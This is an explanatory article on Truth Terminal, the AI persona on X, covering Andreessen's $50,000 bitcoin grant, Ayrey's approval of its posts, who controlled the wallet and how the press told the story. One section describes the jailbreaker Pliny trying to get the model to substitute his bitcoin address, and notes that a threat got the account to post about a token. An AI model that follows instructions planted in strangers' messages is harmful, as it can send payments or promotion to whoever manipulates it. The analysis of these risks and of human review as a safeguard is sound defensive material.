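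The model then continued the text. In a published log from the project, the context was formatted like a computer terminal and included a warning in capitals that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter. The model responded with "twitter post" and a message in quotation marks about a dream of being a machine learning model caught in a loop. The message ended, "I am very grateful to be human."

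A command like that takes effect only if a separate program recognises it, extracts the message and sends it to X with the account's credentials. Ayrey approved posts before publication. International Business Times reported that week that he filtered the responses "to check for isms and infohazards", meaning racism, sexism and the like, and information that could harm readers. Siwei Guai Guai likewise reports that the model generated all the posts and that Ayrey released a selection of them after review.

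The approval step also let Ayrey decide whom Truth Terminal answered. He could withhold a draft reply, or keep a stranger's message out of the model's context so it never drafted one. According to Pirate Wires, he later automated some of this with a filter that reduced the account's exchanges about cryptocurrency. In July he had little reason to withhold a reply to Andreessen.

### Ayrey's account of his role

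In July Ayrey said that Truth Terminal's "tweets are its own" and that its personality was "extremely real". In October he went further, saying that the model had written all the tweets itself and that he had not injected information into its prompts (as translated in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*). Ettinger reports that Ayrey had the log-ins for the X account but said he didn't post from it. Ayrey also said he was monitoring the account in real time to reinforce its learning.

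DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that he watched the posts in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist". He said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original Goatse picture.

The claim that Ayrey wrote none of the posts rests mainly on his own word, since a post he typed himself would look the same on X as one from the model. According to the podcast, Andreessen had the same doubt and wondered whether Ayrey was just a very funny man writing in character, until Ayrey sent him a large quantity of chat logs. Those logs also came from Ayrey, but inventing them would have been much more work than running the model, and nothing in the July exchange requires a hidden human writer.

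Ayrey's statement about prompts is harder to accept literally, because somebody wrote the terminal instructions and he openly asked the model questions, including the one about $5 million. He was probably making the narrower and plausible claim that he had not secretly told it what to post, especially about GOAT, which people were trading heavily at the time.

The two deletions are very weak evidence of how much Ayrey filtered, because the drafts he rejected left no public trace. In March 2025 Pirate Wires quoted him on "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", so he did withhold some drafts, but he has not said how many.

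It is a little odd that he had anything to delete if he approved every post beforehand. A posting command could include the web address of a picture, so he may have approved the words without opening the link. He may also have relaxed the review by October, when DL News described him as monitoring the posts. But Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, from the same month, says he still approved them. In July, according to both contemporary reports, he reviewed posts before they were published.

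### How choosing among drafts steers a persona

Ayrey could have changed the account's character without editing a word, by choosing among the model's answers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers.

Suppose that one draft in ten mentions money. If Ayrey always published the first draft, one post in ten would mention money. If he instead generated eight drafts each time and chose one about money whenever he could, the share would be:

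1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57, or 57 per cent

The model would have written every word, and its own tendencies would not have changed at all.

Rejecting drafts has a similar effect, and is closer to what Ayrey described in July. Let *p* be the share of drafts on some topic, *a* the fraction of those that he approves, and *b* the fraction of all other drafts that he approves. The topic's share of the published posts is then:

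*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If a fifth of the drafts are about Goatse, and Ayrey approves 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest, then 43 per cent of the published posts are about Goatse (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24)).

The published posts can then influence the next drafts, because the model's memory puts some of those posts back into its context. If each new batch of drafts matched the last batch of posts, the same approval rates would raise Goatse's share from 43 per cent to 69 and then 87. A real model's drafts would match its posts less closely, because its fine-tuning and other people's replies also affect what it writes.

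These rates are invented, and how much Ayrey steered the persona depends on the real ones. If he rejected only racist or hazardous drafts, *a* and *b* would be almost equal for most topics, and he would hardly have steered it at all. If he also rejected dull drafts, he would have steered it strongly towards whatever he found funny.

He described a more active method in his interview with Agnew. "I select branches on this," he said, adding that he looked for the salient parts and worked towards novelty. In branching, the model writes several continuations of a passage, the user picks one, and the process repeats from there. With four options at each of five points, the user reads 20 short passages but chooses among 4^5, or 1,024, possible texts. The interview took place after GOAT had made the account famous, and Ayrey didn't say whether he had composed the July replies this way.

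Blockworks guesses that Ayrey nudged the account towards Andreessen. The account could have turned to Andreessen without a hidden instruction, because his posts about Truth Terminal were likely to bring his name into its context. But Ayrey did help the conversation continue by approving the replies.

### Pliny's attempt to redirect the money

Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, tried to redirect the $50,000. Jailbreaking means finding wording that makes a language model ignore its developers' limits. On the podcast, Pliny is described as one of the independent hackers in Ayrey's field, able to break a newly released model quickly. The attempt may well have been a prank, but it is a good test of how well the money was protected.

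The model itself offered little protection. It processed strangers' messages and its instructions as one text and could not reliably tell which to follow. If Ayrey started from the base version of Llama, the model also lacked Meta's training in refusing requests. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. A skilled jailbreaker could presumably have got it to draft almost anything.

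Ayrey's review mattered most before Andreessen paid. Andreessen had asked for a bitcoin address, and if Truth Terminal had replied with Pliny's instead of its own, he could have sent Pliny the full amount. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment once the network has confirmed it. Controlling Truth Terminal's private key would not have helped, because the money would never have reached its wallet. Ayrey would have been the only safeguard if the model had gone along with the swap. He confirmed that the grant arrived, so no swap took place.

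Once the bitcoin was in the wallet, the model's output could not move it. No report from July describes a connection between that output and the private key. Without one, a perfect jailbreak might have made Truth Terminal promise Pliny all the bitcoin, but could not have made it send any.

The remaining route was to persuade Ayrey, who would have had to decide himself to send Pliny the money. This was conceivable, since he told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and he did build it an image generator. According to Pirate Wires, a hacker in Australia later targeted Ayrey directly, broke in and was "rugging people", which means promoting a coin and then leaving its buyers with worthless holdings. The hacker did not need to trick the model to do this.

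### The imaginary wallet and the real one

According to Andreessen, the model described itself as owning a bitcoin wallet, part of the imaginary "exocortex", before Ayrey supplied a real one. The sequence is believable because a language model can write about a wallet that doesn't exist.

An imaginary wallet could not have received the grant, though. Wallet software calculates the last few characters of a bitcoin address from the rest to catch typing errors, and it refuses to pay an address that fails this check. In the older address format, the check has 2^32 possible values, so a made-up address has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. If one did pass, nobody would have its private key, and any bitcoin sent there would be lost.

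In July, Ayrey confirmed that he had created Truth Terminal's real wallet, according to DL News. This is the best evidence about who controlled the grant. A person who creates an ordinary wallet can see and copy its private key, or a list of words from which software can recalculate the key. Ayrey could have given up sole control only by involving someone else in creating the wallet or by moving the money later.

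The address then appeared in one of Truth Terminal's posts. The model could not have predicted the address on its own, so most likely Ayrey or his software put it into the context and the model copied it, though Ayrey could also have added it to the post himself. One wrong character would almost certainly have made the address invalid, so he had good reason to check this post carefully.

### Conor Grogan's offer

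After Andreessen paid, Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered to help Truth Terminal generate a wallet securely. International Business Times reported the offer but not whether Ayrey accepted it.

The offer was sensible because an AI persona has no obvious place to keep a private key. If Ayrey had put the key in the model's context, the model could have repeated it in a post, and anyone who saw the post could have emptied the wallet. This risk was particularly high for Truth Terminal because it regularly talked to strangers.

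Ayrey could instead have kept the key in a separate program and given the model a payment command, much like its posting command. The model could then have spent money without reading the key. Strangers could have tried to talk it into paying them, though a spending limit would have reduced that risk. Even with a limit, Ayrey could still have read the key or changed the program.

A wallet that requires several signatures (multisig) would have limited Ayrey as well. Bitcoin lets an owner set up an address with three keys, any two of which must sign each payment. If Ayrey, Grogan and the model's software had each held one, none of them could have spent the money alone. But Ayrey could still have accessed the software's key, so a real check on him would have required other people to hold two of the keys.

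Ayrey later adopted such an arrangement for the donated tokens. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that he announced on 27 November, evidently in 2024, that he was moving Truth Terminal's treasury to a "globally distributed multisig address". This was more than four months after the grant. There is no sign that the original bitcoin wallet had this protection.

### The bitcoin's trail

Only Ettinger reports that most of the bitcoin moved through other wallets, and he does not give the wallets' addresses or the dates or number of transfers.

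The movement is less suspicious than it sounds. Bitcoin records each incoming payment as a separate lump instead of adding it to a running balance as a bank does, and the owner has to spend each lump whole. The wallet software sends the required part to the recipient and returns the rest to the owner as change, often at a new address.

Suppose Ayrey had used the grant to pay someone $1,000 at the July price. The wallet would have used up the whole lump as follows, ignoring the network's fee:

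- 0.0173 bitcoin to the recipient
- 0.8491 bitcoin to a new address that Ayrey controlled

If Ayrey spent only 2 per cent of the money, an observer would see the other 98 per cent move to an unfamiliar address. Five small purchases in a row could move the remainder through five new addresses, so the trail Ettinger describes could come from routine spending. It could also come from a transfer to safer storage, perhaps with Grogan's help, or from a deliberate attempt to make the money hard to follow.

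When a single payment combines money from several Bitcoin addresses, analysts can guess that one person probably controls all of them, because spending from each address requires its own signature. But Andreessen's grant arrived as a single sum, so analysts couldn't use this method to link addresses as long as the owner passed the grant along without adding other money.

Copying a key leaves no trace on the blockchain, so Ayrey could have given a copy to a lawyer or a friend in July without changing the on-chain record. A transfer to a new address, meanwhile, may leave the same person in control. A new owner who wanted to shut Ayrey out would have had to move the bitcoin to an address whose key Ayrey had never seen.

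### What the model could do with its wallet

In ChainCatcher's version of the podcast, Andreessen says Ayrey gave the model a bitcoin wallet and "granted access". The evidence from October suggests that the model could not make payments, though "granted access" could mean that it was able to.

According to Ettinger, Ayrey said over the weekend of 12 and 13 October that he was going to add integrations that would let Truth Terminal read its wallet balance and act on it. At that point, the model's only information about its money apparently came from what people wrote in its context, although anyone on X could look up the balance. The model therefore probably could not spend the money either.

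In a 21 October post quoted by IQ.wiki, Ayrey described a "strong pull towards giving TT the ability to transact on the blockchain", which he called the least interesting part of the project. He evidently had not done so. The same day, he stated that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, "trust or similar", designed to meet Truth Terminal's needs. He was explaining what would happen to the donated tokens and did not expressly mention the July bitcoin, but he had also created the bitcoin wallet, so he most likely controlled both.

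Two days later, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, asked Truth Terminal whether it wanted its own wallet. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* quotes part of the answer: "I have no personal autonomy because I have no wallet." By then, press reports credited the account with nearly $10 million. The model had earlier described a wallet that didn't exist, and it now denied having one while Ayrey was managing millions of dollars in its name. Its posts are therefore not reliable evidence of what it owned, though the second was close to the truth about what it could spend.

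### Whom Andreessen paid

On 15 October, Andreessen wrote on X that he had sent the grant "to @truth_terminal and its creator @AndyAyrey", according to DL News. A week later, he conceded on the podcast that paying the bot was in reality the same as sending money to Ayrey. Yet in the podcast summary on its website, his firm calls Truth Terminal an "autonomous chatbot" that generates content "independently", and says he granted the money to "it".

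Protos argues that Andreessen knew all along that he was paying a person, and that both men played up the story of a robot recipient. It also points out that Ayrey owned the assets and so had the legal duties that came with them, such as honesty in advertising. The practical objection to calling the bot autonomous is that only Ayrey could answer for a complaint about the money.

*Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis firm Arkham, goes furthest in treating the account as independent. It calls Truth Terminal potentially the first AI millionaire and imagines software with "financial sovereignty". It acknowledges that the AI relied on people to create its wallet, but understates their role, because the person who created the July wallet could keep using its key.

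Andreessen's description on the podcast, that he negotiated with the bot and paid Ayrey, is the accurate one. Ayrey could ignore any of the model's requests, and the model could do nothing about it. Arkham's side still has some merit, because the model's posts attracted Andreessen's attention, its list shaped the terms of the grant, and Ayrey treated some of its requests as reasons to act. Few other chatbots had that much influence over money.

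The legal entity could have given someone other than Ayrey a say. In January 2025 he set up a foundation that, according to Pirate Wires, allows the AI to enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Vasileva also reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that there was a council, and that lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey an outsized tax bill.

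None of this existed in July 2024, when Ayrey could also change the model's code or terminate the bot whenever he liked, as Protos notes. The model ran on servers he rented from Amazon, so he could have stopped it by shutting them down, then restarted it later as long as he kept a copy of the weights.

| Power | Who held it in July 2024 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The model, using a context that Ayrey's software assembled | Ayrey's word, supported by chat logs he supplied |
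| Publish | Ayrey, through the approval step | International Business Times and Siwei Guai Guai, both in July |
| Delete | Ayrey; X could also remove posts | He had the log-ins and later reported two deletions |
| Receive | Ayrey, through the wallet he had created | His confirmation in July, reported by DL News |
| Spend | Ayrey, and anyone to whom he had given the key | Inferred from his creation of the wallet; the blockchain cannot confirm it |
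| Shut down | Ayrey; Amazon could also have cut off the servers | Protos on his control, Siwei Guai Guai on the servers |

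## Why Andreessen paid

Andreessen gave his fullest known explanation of the grant on The Ben & Marc Show, his podcast with Horowitz, in an episode that a16z released on 22 October 2024. He said he found Truth Terminal funny, considered investing, saw nothing to invest in, and gave money for experiments instead. By then GOAT was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and his small decision from July had become famous.

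ChainCatcher's English text of the episode is not a reliable record of Andreessen's exact words. It is based on a Chinese translation by BlockBeats, which also reorganised the conversation for readability. The text contains what look like speech-recognition errors, such as "gochi" for Goatse and "Go CS Maximus" for Goatseus Maximus. The speaker labels are also unreliable. Horowitz appears to say that he exchanged private messages with Ayrey, but in the next paragraph Andreessen says that Ayrey sent him the logs, so Andreessen probably said both. The text is reliable enough for the substance of Andreessen's reasons, but not for exact phrases or dates.

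### A bot with nothing to invest in

Andreessen said in October that he had come across the account early, started talking to it and found its posts very funny. International Business Times had already reported in July that he "appeared amused". He was also interested in AI and humour more generally. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that he thought AI could save comedy.

He was also interested in what he believed the model had been trained on. On the podcast he said that Ayrey had trained it on the complete works of Nick Land, a philosopher associated with accelerationism, and on media theorists such as Jean Baudrillard and Marshall McLuhan. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists Land among its "patron saints". Ayrey has described the training text as mostly his own chat logs, so Andreessen may have been wrong about the complete works. But if Andreessen already believed in July that the model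 had been trained on these writers, the account would have looked to him like an experiment with ideas he cared about.

He could take part in the experiment too, and counted himself among the people whose replies were influencing the account's later posts.

When the account started asking for money, Andreessen said, he first thought of sending it a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions of a proposed investment. He then decided that it was a random bot and not worth investing in. It had plenty of ideas, such as buying its own server farm in a lush forest and living beside a stream, but no coherent business plan.

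In this account, Andreessen was responding to a request from the model, but in the July posts he raised the idea of a grant before the model produced its list. The rest of his explanation fits the posts well. He wrote "grant instead of an investment" at the time, so he did not invent the distinction after GOAT made the story famous.

Andreessen was also used to giving grants like this. He said a16z had a programme that had been giving small research grants to people who experimented with language models outside the big companies. He and Horowitz compared these people to the hackers of the early internet and the inventors of early cars and telephones. They named Ayrey, Eric Hartford and the jailbreaker Pliny. Hartford releases open models trained to refuse much less. ChainCatcher's text does not make clear which of them had received money, or how much.

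Truth Terminal's grant seems to have been separate from that programme. Andreessen said "I" when he described the $50,000 and "we" when he described the research grants, and a16z's summary of the episode likewise says that "he" decided to make the grant. Pronouns in a text that has been translated twice are weak evidence, but the two sources agree. Andreessen most likely used his own money to do, publicly and on a whim, what his firm already did more formally. The firm's open-source AI programme gave Ayrey a separate grant the following year.

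### His complaint about restricted chatbots

Andreessen and Horowitz spent much of the podcast's opening complaining about ordinary chatbots. They said most large companies' models had strict limits on what they would discuss, with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, a partial exception. Andreessen compared these chatbots to a mix of a bad schoolteacher and a bad human resources department, ready to scold the user for any small departure from the norm. Horowitz blamed what he called AI safety movements for a frenzy about safety that had turned into suppressing speech.

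They presented Truth Terminal as an example of what a model could do without such limits. It was crude, it made them laugh, and no large company would have released it. Andreessen cared about the issue well beyond this account. That December, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. His first public words about the account, "FREE @truth_terminal", were a joke, but they fit this complaint.

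But Truth Terminal doesn't fit the argument well, because Ayrey filtered its posts too, doing by hand some of what the companies try to do through training. One person can check a few dozen posts a day, and would let through a good obscene joke that a cautious company would block. A company with millions of users can't have someone read every answer before it appears.

The origin of the Goatse material also counts against the complaint. The mock religion was invented by two copies of Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, a company known for its concern with safety. According to the podcast, Ayrey's circle considered Claude the most creative model available. Its training clearly had not removed its capacity for strange or obscene writing, which emerged when Ayrey set up the conversation in the right way. Andreessen could fairly reply that an ordinary user asking ordinary questions would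 rarely have seen such writing.

### How he checked that the bot was real

Andreessen had doubted that the account's posts were written without a hidden human writer. Chat logs he received through private messages with Ayrey settled those doubts. The logs included conversations from the model's training, and some of this material later appeared on the Infinite Backrooms website. Andreessen also noticed how often the account posted.

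This check was reasonable for a $50,000 gift, but not strict. Andreessen could have asked Ayrey to run the model during a video call and given it new questions, or asked for a copy of the weights and had an engineer run them, but the podcast doesn't mention either.

It is harder to say when Andreessen made the check. He said the private messages went on for a few months, but only 23 days passed between Truth Terminal's first post, on 17 June, and his offer of the money. Several of his other dates are also imprecise.

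| What he said in October | What it implies | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The account had been active for eight or nine months | A start in January or February 2024 | Wrong; it was about four months old |
| He found it around late spring | Before the solstice on 20 June | Possible, but only in its first four days |
| He messaged Ayrey for a few months | Contact from June to October | Fits, if most of the messages came after the grant |
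| It asked for money around July | The list of 9 July | Right |

"Eight or nine months" is longer than even the Infinite Backrooms had been online, since Ayrey put it up in March. Andreessen was probably guessing. "Late spring" may loosely mean June, and The Information reports that he started following the account in the summer, seemingly out of nowhere.

The simplest explanation for the "few months" is that Andreessen was describing the whole correspondence. The podcast came out 127 days after the first post, a little over four months. He could have asked Ayrey some questions in June or early July, received enough logs to satisfy himself, sent the money and kept writing to Ayrey until October.

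Andreessen said on the podcast that he discovered Truth Terminal after it had started posting on X. He and Ayrey could have been in touch before the account opened, since the model already existed by then, but there is no known report of earlier contact.

Andreessen was vague about the timing, and some retellings give an impossible sequence. Index.vn says that the account started posting in June 2024 and that he engaged with it in early July "after months of private messaging". All Global News says more cautiously that he confirmed the bot's authenticity through direct communication and then paid. That is plausible and matches the order in which he told the story, but he would have had about three weeks at most to satisfy himself that the bot was authentic. He may also have paid while he still had doubts, since a billionaire who enjoys an account doesn't need to be certain about it before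 giving it $50,000.

### Money for machines

A larger argument on the podcast was that AI programs will need cryptocurrency to pay one another. Andreessen said that existing payment systems are designed for a person on each side. Banks want to know who their customers are, and a program cannot open an account in its own name. Cryptocurrency networks have no such requirement.

Horowitz added that this would make very small payments possible. Card companies usually charge a fixed fee plus a percentage. At 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent, a common American rate, a one-cent payment would cost more than 30 cents to process. A program buying one fact from another for a cent would need something cheaper. Bitcoin's network fee in 2024 was often a dollar or more per payment, but some other blockchains charged a fraction of a cent.

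Andreessen gave examples of what might follow. A bot could raise money for a film and hire actors, or buy data to train on. Another could study the electricity market, work out that $500,000 of solar panels in one part of North Carolina would be profitable, and invite the public to fund them. He thought Truth Terminal might be the first case of AI and cryptocurrency coming together.

This is a weak explanation for the July grant. The posts from the exchange contain no such argument, and Ayrey had announced a bitcoin wallet before anyone mentioned a grant, so Andreessen did not choose bitcoin to make a point about machines. The payment did not need cryptocurrency either. Ayrey could have received a bank transfer, and Andreessen conceded that paying the bot meant paying Ayrey. Bitcoin mostly made the gift quicker and more fun to watch. Andreessen may have had the larger idea in mind in July,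 but the evidence for it comes from October.

He has kept to the idea since. In April 2026 he told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that he thought "AI is the crypto killer app", meaning the use that would make cryptocurrency indispensable. He also recalled error code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's early designers reserved for online payments but which never came into general use. He agreed that failing to build payments into the web had been a mistake, and said cryptocurrency, especially stablecoins (coins designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), now offered a way to fix it. In October 2026 his firm renamed its crypto fund and widened it to cover AI and autonomous machines.

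One of his examples in the 2026 interview weakens the case for cryptocurrency. He said that friends had given their AI agents bank accounts and credit cards, and guessed that perhaps 5,000 people had done so. An agent run by a person, as Truth Terminal was by Ayrey, can use that person's ordinary money. An agent needs cryptocurrency only if nobody runs it or if its payments are too small for a card.

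The same interview gives a better clue to his attitude in July. He said the way to find out what an agent can do is to let it try everything, and called the people who hand over their accounts "martyrs to the progress of human civilization". He expected bots to loot some of those accounts within 20 minutes, and said he was not handing over his own. The 2024 grant let him watch a similar experiment at a fixed price, without risking his own accounts.

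### His financial interests

Andreessen had no stake in Truth Terminal, and he opened the podcast by saying that neither he nor a16z had any connection to GOAT. He did have interests in the technologies involved, and he mentioned on the podcast that he sat on Meta's board. Meta earned nothing directly from Ayrey's use of its Llama model, but it stood to gain if developers built popular things with Llama. Meta would not have chosen to promote the model through an account devoted to an obscene image.

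His interest in cryptocurrency is more relevant to the argument about payments. According to a16z, he also sits on the board of Coinbase, one of its portfolio companies, which earns fees when people trade coins. If millions of AI programs started paying one another in cryptocurrency, Coinbase and a16z's crypto funds would probably do very well. ChainCatcher's version of the podcast includes the Meta disclosure but no mention of Coinbase, though the translators may have cut one.

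He also gains if people worry that they can't tell bots from humans. In the Latent Space interview he argued that bots had become too good to detect and that people would need a cryptographic way to prove they were human. His firm backs World, a project that offers this, and he acknowledged that "we're partisans".

Andreessen's financial interests don't make a hidden motive for the grant likely, since a $50,000 gift to an obscure account could hardly move the value of Meta or Coinbase. They are a better reason to be careful with the lessons he drew in October, when a popular story about a bot and a coin happened to support markets in which his firm had invested billions.

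### Support, amusement or publicity

The evidence from July most strongly suggests that Andreessen wanted to support Ayrey's project. He asked what the model needed, accepted a list of mostly practical items and asked for updates. International Business Times reported that Ayrey confirmed the money was meant to help improve the bot. If Andreessen had only wanted to reward a good joke, he could have sent a much smaller tip without asking what the model needed.

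Andreessen chose this project over the many others that could have used $50,000 because it amused him. The sum was about 0.001% of his firm's $4.5 billion crypto fund, so he did not need a serious reason to spend it.

Publicity is harder to judge as a motive. Andreessen was probably already in private contact with Ayrey, so he could have sent the money privately, but he chose to negotiate in front of an audience that shared his views on AI. His firm, though, is not known to have promoted the grant until GOAT took off three months later. It then released the podcast, a16z crypto's *AI bots & memecoins* ran the same conversation as a special episode for cryptocurrency listeners, and the show notes for an episode on AI policy the next month linked to an interview with Ayrey.

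The October podcast also had a political use. Horowitz complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, prosecuted the makers of useful tokens but left memecoins alone. He said this was because the regulator objects when a coin's maker knows more than its buyers, and there is nothing to know about a memecoin. GOAT illustrated his point well, and the episode came out two weeks before the presidential election. Andreessen could not have planned this in July, because GOAT did not exist yet.

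## How the press told the story

The press covered the grant in three waves. In July 2024, a handful of outlets reported it as a curiosity. In October, after the GOAT coin surged, outlets presented it as the beginning of a story about an AI millionaire. From December, magazines and newsletters ran long features about Ayrey and his bot. Outlets had reported in July that a person was choosing the posts, but several later articles left this out, so the coverage did not get steadily more accurate.

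### July 2024

Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Andreessen had sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an AI bot on X. International Business Times headlined its report "Permissionless Funding", a phrase cryptocurrency enthusiasts were using approvingly to mean that no bank or other gatekeeper had to agree to the payment. The report consists almost entirely of quotations and paraphrases of the posts, and is largely accurate except for the day of the week.

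Walker was less consistent about the bot's autonomy. The article called Truth Terminal "supposedly autonomous" in its first sentence and simply "autonomous" soon afterwards. It then reported that some people doubted the bot's independence, and that Ayrey acknowledged prompting the model and posting its output. Walker also called the fundraising "certainly a milestone in the development of artificial intelligence", which is too generous, because chatbots could already write a budget on request and only the payment was new.

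Ayrey was open about his role that month. Know Your Meme quotes a post of his from mid-July: "there's no unsupervised posting yet".

The exaggeration in July was mostly in headlines and summaries. Siwei Guai Guai gave the most detailed account of the exchange, but its summary described a robot that issues its own currency, hires people and optimises its own hardware. Truth Terminal had then only posted about doing these things. Walker's headline, which described the grant as money to launch a Goatse memecoin, probably did more harm. It appeared three months before GOAT existed, so anyone who found it in October could easily conclude that Andreessen had paid for GOAT.

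### October 2024

On 10 October Truth Terminal posted about a new species called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". An anonymous user of Pump.fun made a memecoin with that name. According to the log in the LessWrong post, someone sent the account a link to the coin 66 minutes after the post about the species. About two hours later Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any, and the account endorsed it 12 minutes after that. Traders rushed to buy the coin, and many sent tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet as gifts. The coin's total value passed $500 million in little more than a week, according to the 2024 paper *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*.

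The popular version, that Andreessen funded an AI which then launched a coin, is wrong on both points, because Andreessen paid into a wallet that Ayrey had created and an outsider launched the coin. There is no known link between the bitcoin and the coin, and the tokens that made Truth Terminal rich on paper were not returns on the $50,000. Pirate Wires reports that some donors sent the account other coins in the hope that the publicity would raise their price.

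*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* treats the episode as an example of hyperstition, an idea that becomes real because people act on it. This reading works only because a stranger read a post about an imaginary animal and created a coin based on it. If the bot had launched the coin itself, it would just have been carrying out its own plan.

Some articles left out the grant. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* never mentions Andreessen. It argues that AI companies attract plenty of attention but too little revenue, while memecoins "turn attention into money", and describes the bot as well on its way to becoming the "first-ever AI millionaire".

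Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed replacing the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, with a test of whether an AI can make a million dollars. Ettinger points out that some people thought Truth Terminal was about to pass it. But it isn't clear that a bot has made money when strangers send it some, and if gifts count, anything could pass with rich enough donors.

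The sums also confused people. A coin's market capitalisation is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it doesn't show how much any one holder owns. By Ettinger's figures, GOAT's market capitalisation on 16 October was over $250 million, while Truth Terminal's wallet held just under $500,000, or about 0.2 per cent of that. Later in the month, Blockworks estimated that Ayrey and Truth Terminal together held about 0.3 per cent of all GOAT, all received as gifts. At Blockworks' valuation of $450 million, their share was worth about $1.35 million, assuming they could have sold it without pushing the price down.

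Know Your Meme's entry reports that the bot became a millionaire on 18 October with "61 tokens of GOAT". That would make each token worth more than $16,000, but GOAT was trading for less than a dollar. The wallet most likely held 61 different kinds of coin.

### The sceptics

Protos published the bluntest correction, in the week when GOAT passed $225 million. It called the popular version a "sensational fake news story" and blamed confirmation bias, because the story confirmed what libertarians, accelerationists and memecoin traders already hoped or feared about AI. According to Protos, one man gave money to another and both played up the robot for social media. It credited Ayrey with "storytelling ability" and treated the episode as a rather good satire on people who don't check facts.

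Protos was right about the money, and Andreessen conceded this on his podcast about a week later. But its article contains minor errors. The headline says Andreessen gave the bitcoin to "an AI agent", which is the claim Protos set out to correct. The text also says he "invested in a human", although the grant gave him no stake in anything.

Ettinger was more cautious, writing that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin "to the bot—or to Ayrey", because it was unclear whether or how the software used the wallet. Ayrey did not answer Ettinger's questions. Ettinger also quoted a sceptic on X who wrote that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone" and that people had "coached" it into its jokes.

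Both accounts understate the model's part. Unless Ayrey lied about who wrote the posts, the model wrote the $5 million answer, the talk of being bought and the list of needs, and Andreessen responded to all three. He had also checked that a model was writing them, so authorship evidently mattered to him. Similarly, someone who buys a zoo elephant's painting knows the money goes to the zoo, but would not pay the same for a painting by the keeper.

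The word "coached" is partly fair, because Ayrey trained the model, asked it questions and chose among its answers. But there is no evidence that he dictated the posts Andreessen answered.

On 20 October, an anonymous X user wrote a more balanced correction, which is preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2024), a collection of the notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The user explained that the "semi-autonomous bot writes its own content", which its human creator then curates and posts. The user cited Decrypt's report on the grant among the sources, so the earlier coverage was still useful for correcting later coverage. It is not known whether X ever displayed the note to other readers.

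### The long features

Wired, TechCrunch, The Information and Pirate Wires ran features, and CoinDesk published a profile, *The Truth Terminal* (2024), on 10 December. The profile's summary line says that the chatbot showed how decentralised AI "can make crypto". This repeats the October error if "make" means create, and still gives the chatbot too much credit if it means earn, since Truth Terminal's tokens were gifts.

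The Information begins with Ayrey's life before Andreessen and correctly says that "someone" else created the coin. But it says the bot began promoting GOAT "immediately" and "unprompted" by Ayrey. Blockworks had similarly called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Both accounts conflict with the LessWrong log, in which Ayrey asked about the coin two hours after the link arrived and the bot endorsed it after his question. According to Know Your Meme, Ayrey said that someone tagged the account and the bot decided to promote the coin.

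The log's times seem reliable, but they run exactly two hours ahead of UTC. It puts the account's first Goatse post at 3:15 a.m. on 8 July, while the post's ID number corresponds to 01:15 UTC. The endorsement came at 23:28 UTC on 10 October, so the log dates it to 11 October and Know Your Meme dates it to the 10th.

"Unprompted" is the wrong word for the model's answer, because Ayrey raised the subject with a model that tended to continue whatever he started, and he approved the answer. He did ask a question rather than give an order, and the model could have produced a refusal.

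In March 2025, Pirate Wires used the story to argue that accidentally creating a badly behaved model had taught Ayrey how to make better ones. Its writer, Blake Dodge, interviewed him at length, and the article includes details that are not in the posts. It is weaker on points that the posts could have settled, such as when the account opened. It also says that Truth Terminal succeeded "all on its own", although it had just described the trader who made the coin and the fans who donated tokens.

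### Retellings since 2025

By 2025 many writers knew that an outsider had made GOAT, but the error about who received the grant persisted. Schmidt, a lawyer, wrote *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires* for Henley & Partners, a firm that advises wealthy people on residence and citizenship. The article correctly credits the coin to an anonymous developer, but says of Andreessen's payment, "Not to a company. Not to a human. But to an AI." It argues that cryptocurrency lets AI agents hold money without human oversight. Truth Terminal is a poor example of this because Ayrey held the money.

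IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, says that the bot runs its account "without human involvement", although the same entry quotes Ayrey saying that he manages the wallet. The entry also wrongly places the bot's interest in a token after the grant. This is a milder version of an error in a16z's summary of the podcast, which said on 22 October 2024 that the funding "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". ChainCatcher repeated a16z's statement almost word for word the next day. The claim probably looked reliable because it came from Andreessen's own firm.

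Short retellings can be accurate. The Collective Intelligence Project's introduction to its interview with Ayrey explains that Truth Terminal got rich by accident, after traders turned its posts into a coin. Some articles that describe the coin correctly still say that a billionaire gave money to an AI, probably because that makes a much better anecdote than a billionaire giving money to a web designer.

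| Subject | Common claim | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The deal came in the account's first week (Pirate Wires) | 8 to 10 July 2024, three weeks after the first post |
| Purpose | To launch a Goatse memecoin (Walker's headline) or promote a religion (the LessWrong post) | A computer, fine-tuning, a reserve, a stipend for Ayrey and a possible token |
| Recipient | An AI and "not a human" (Schmidt) | A wallet that Ayrey had created |
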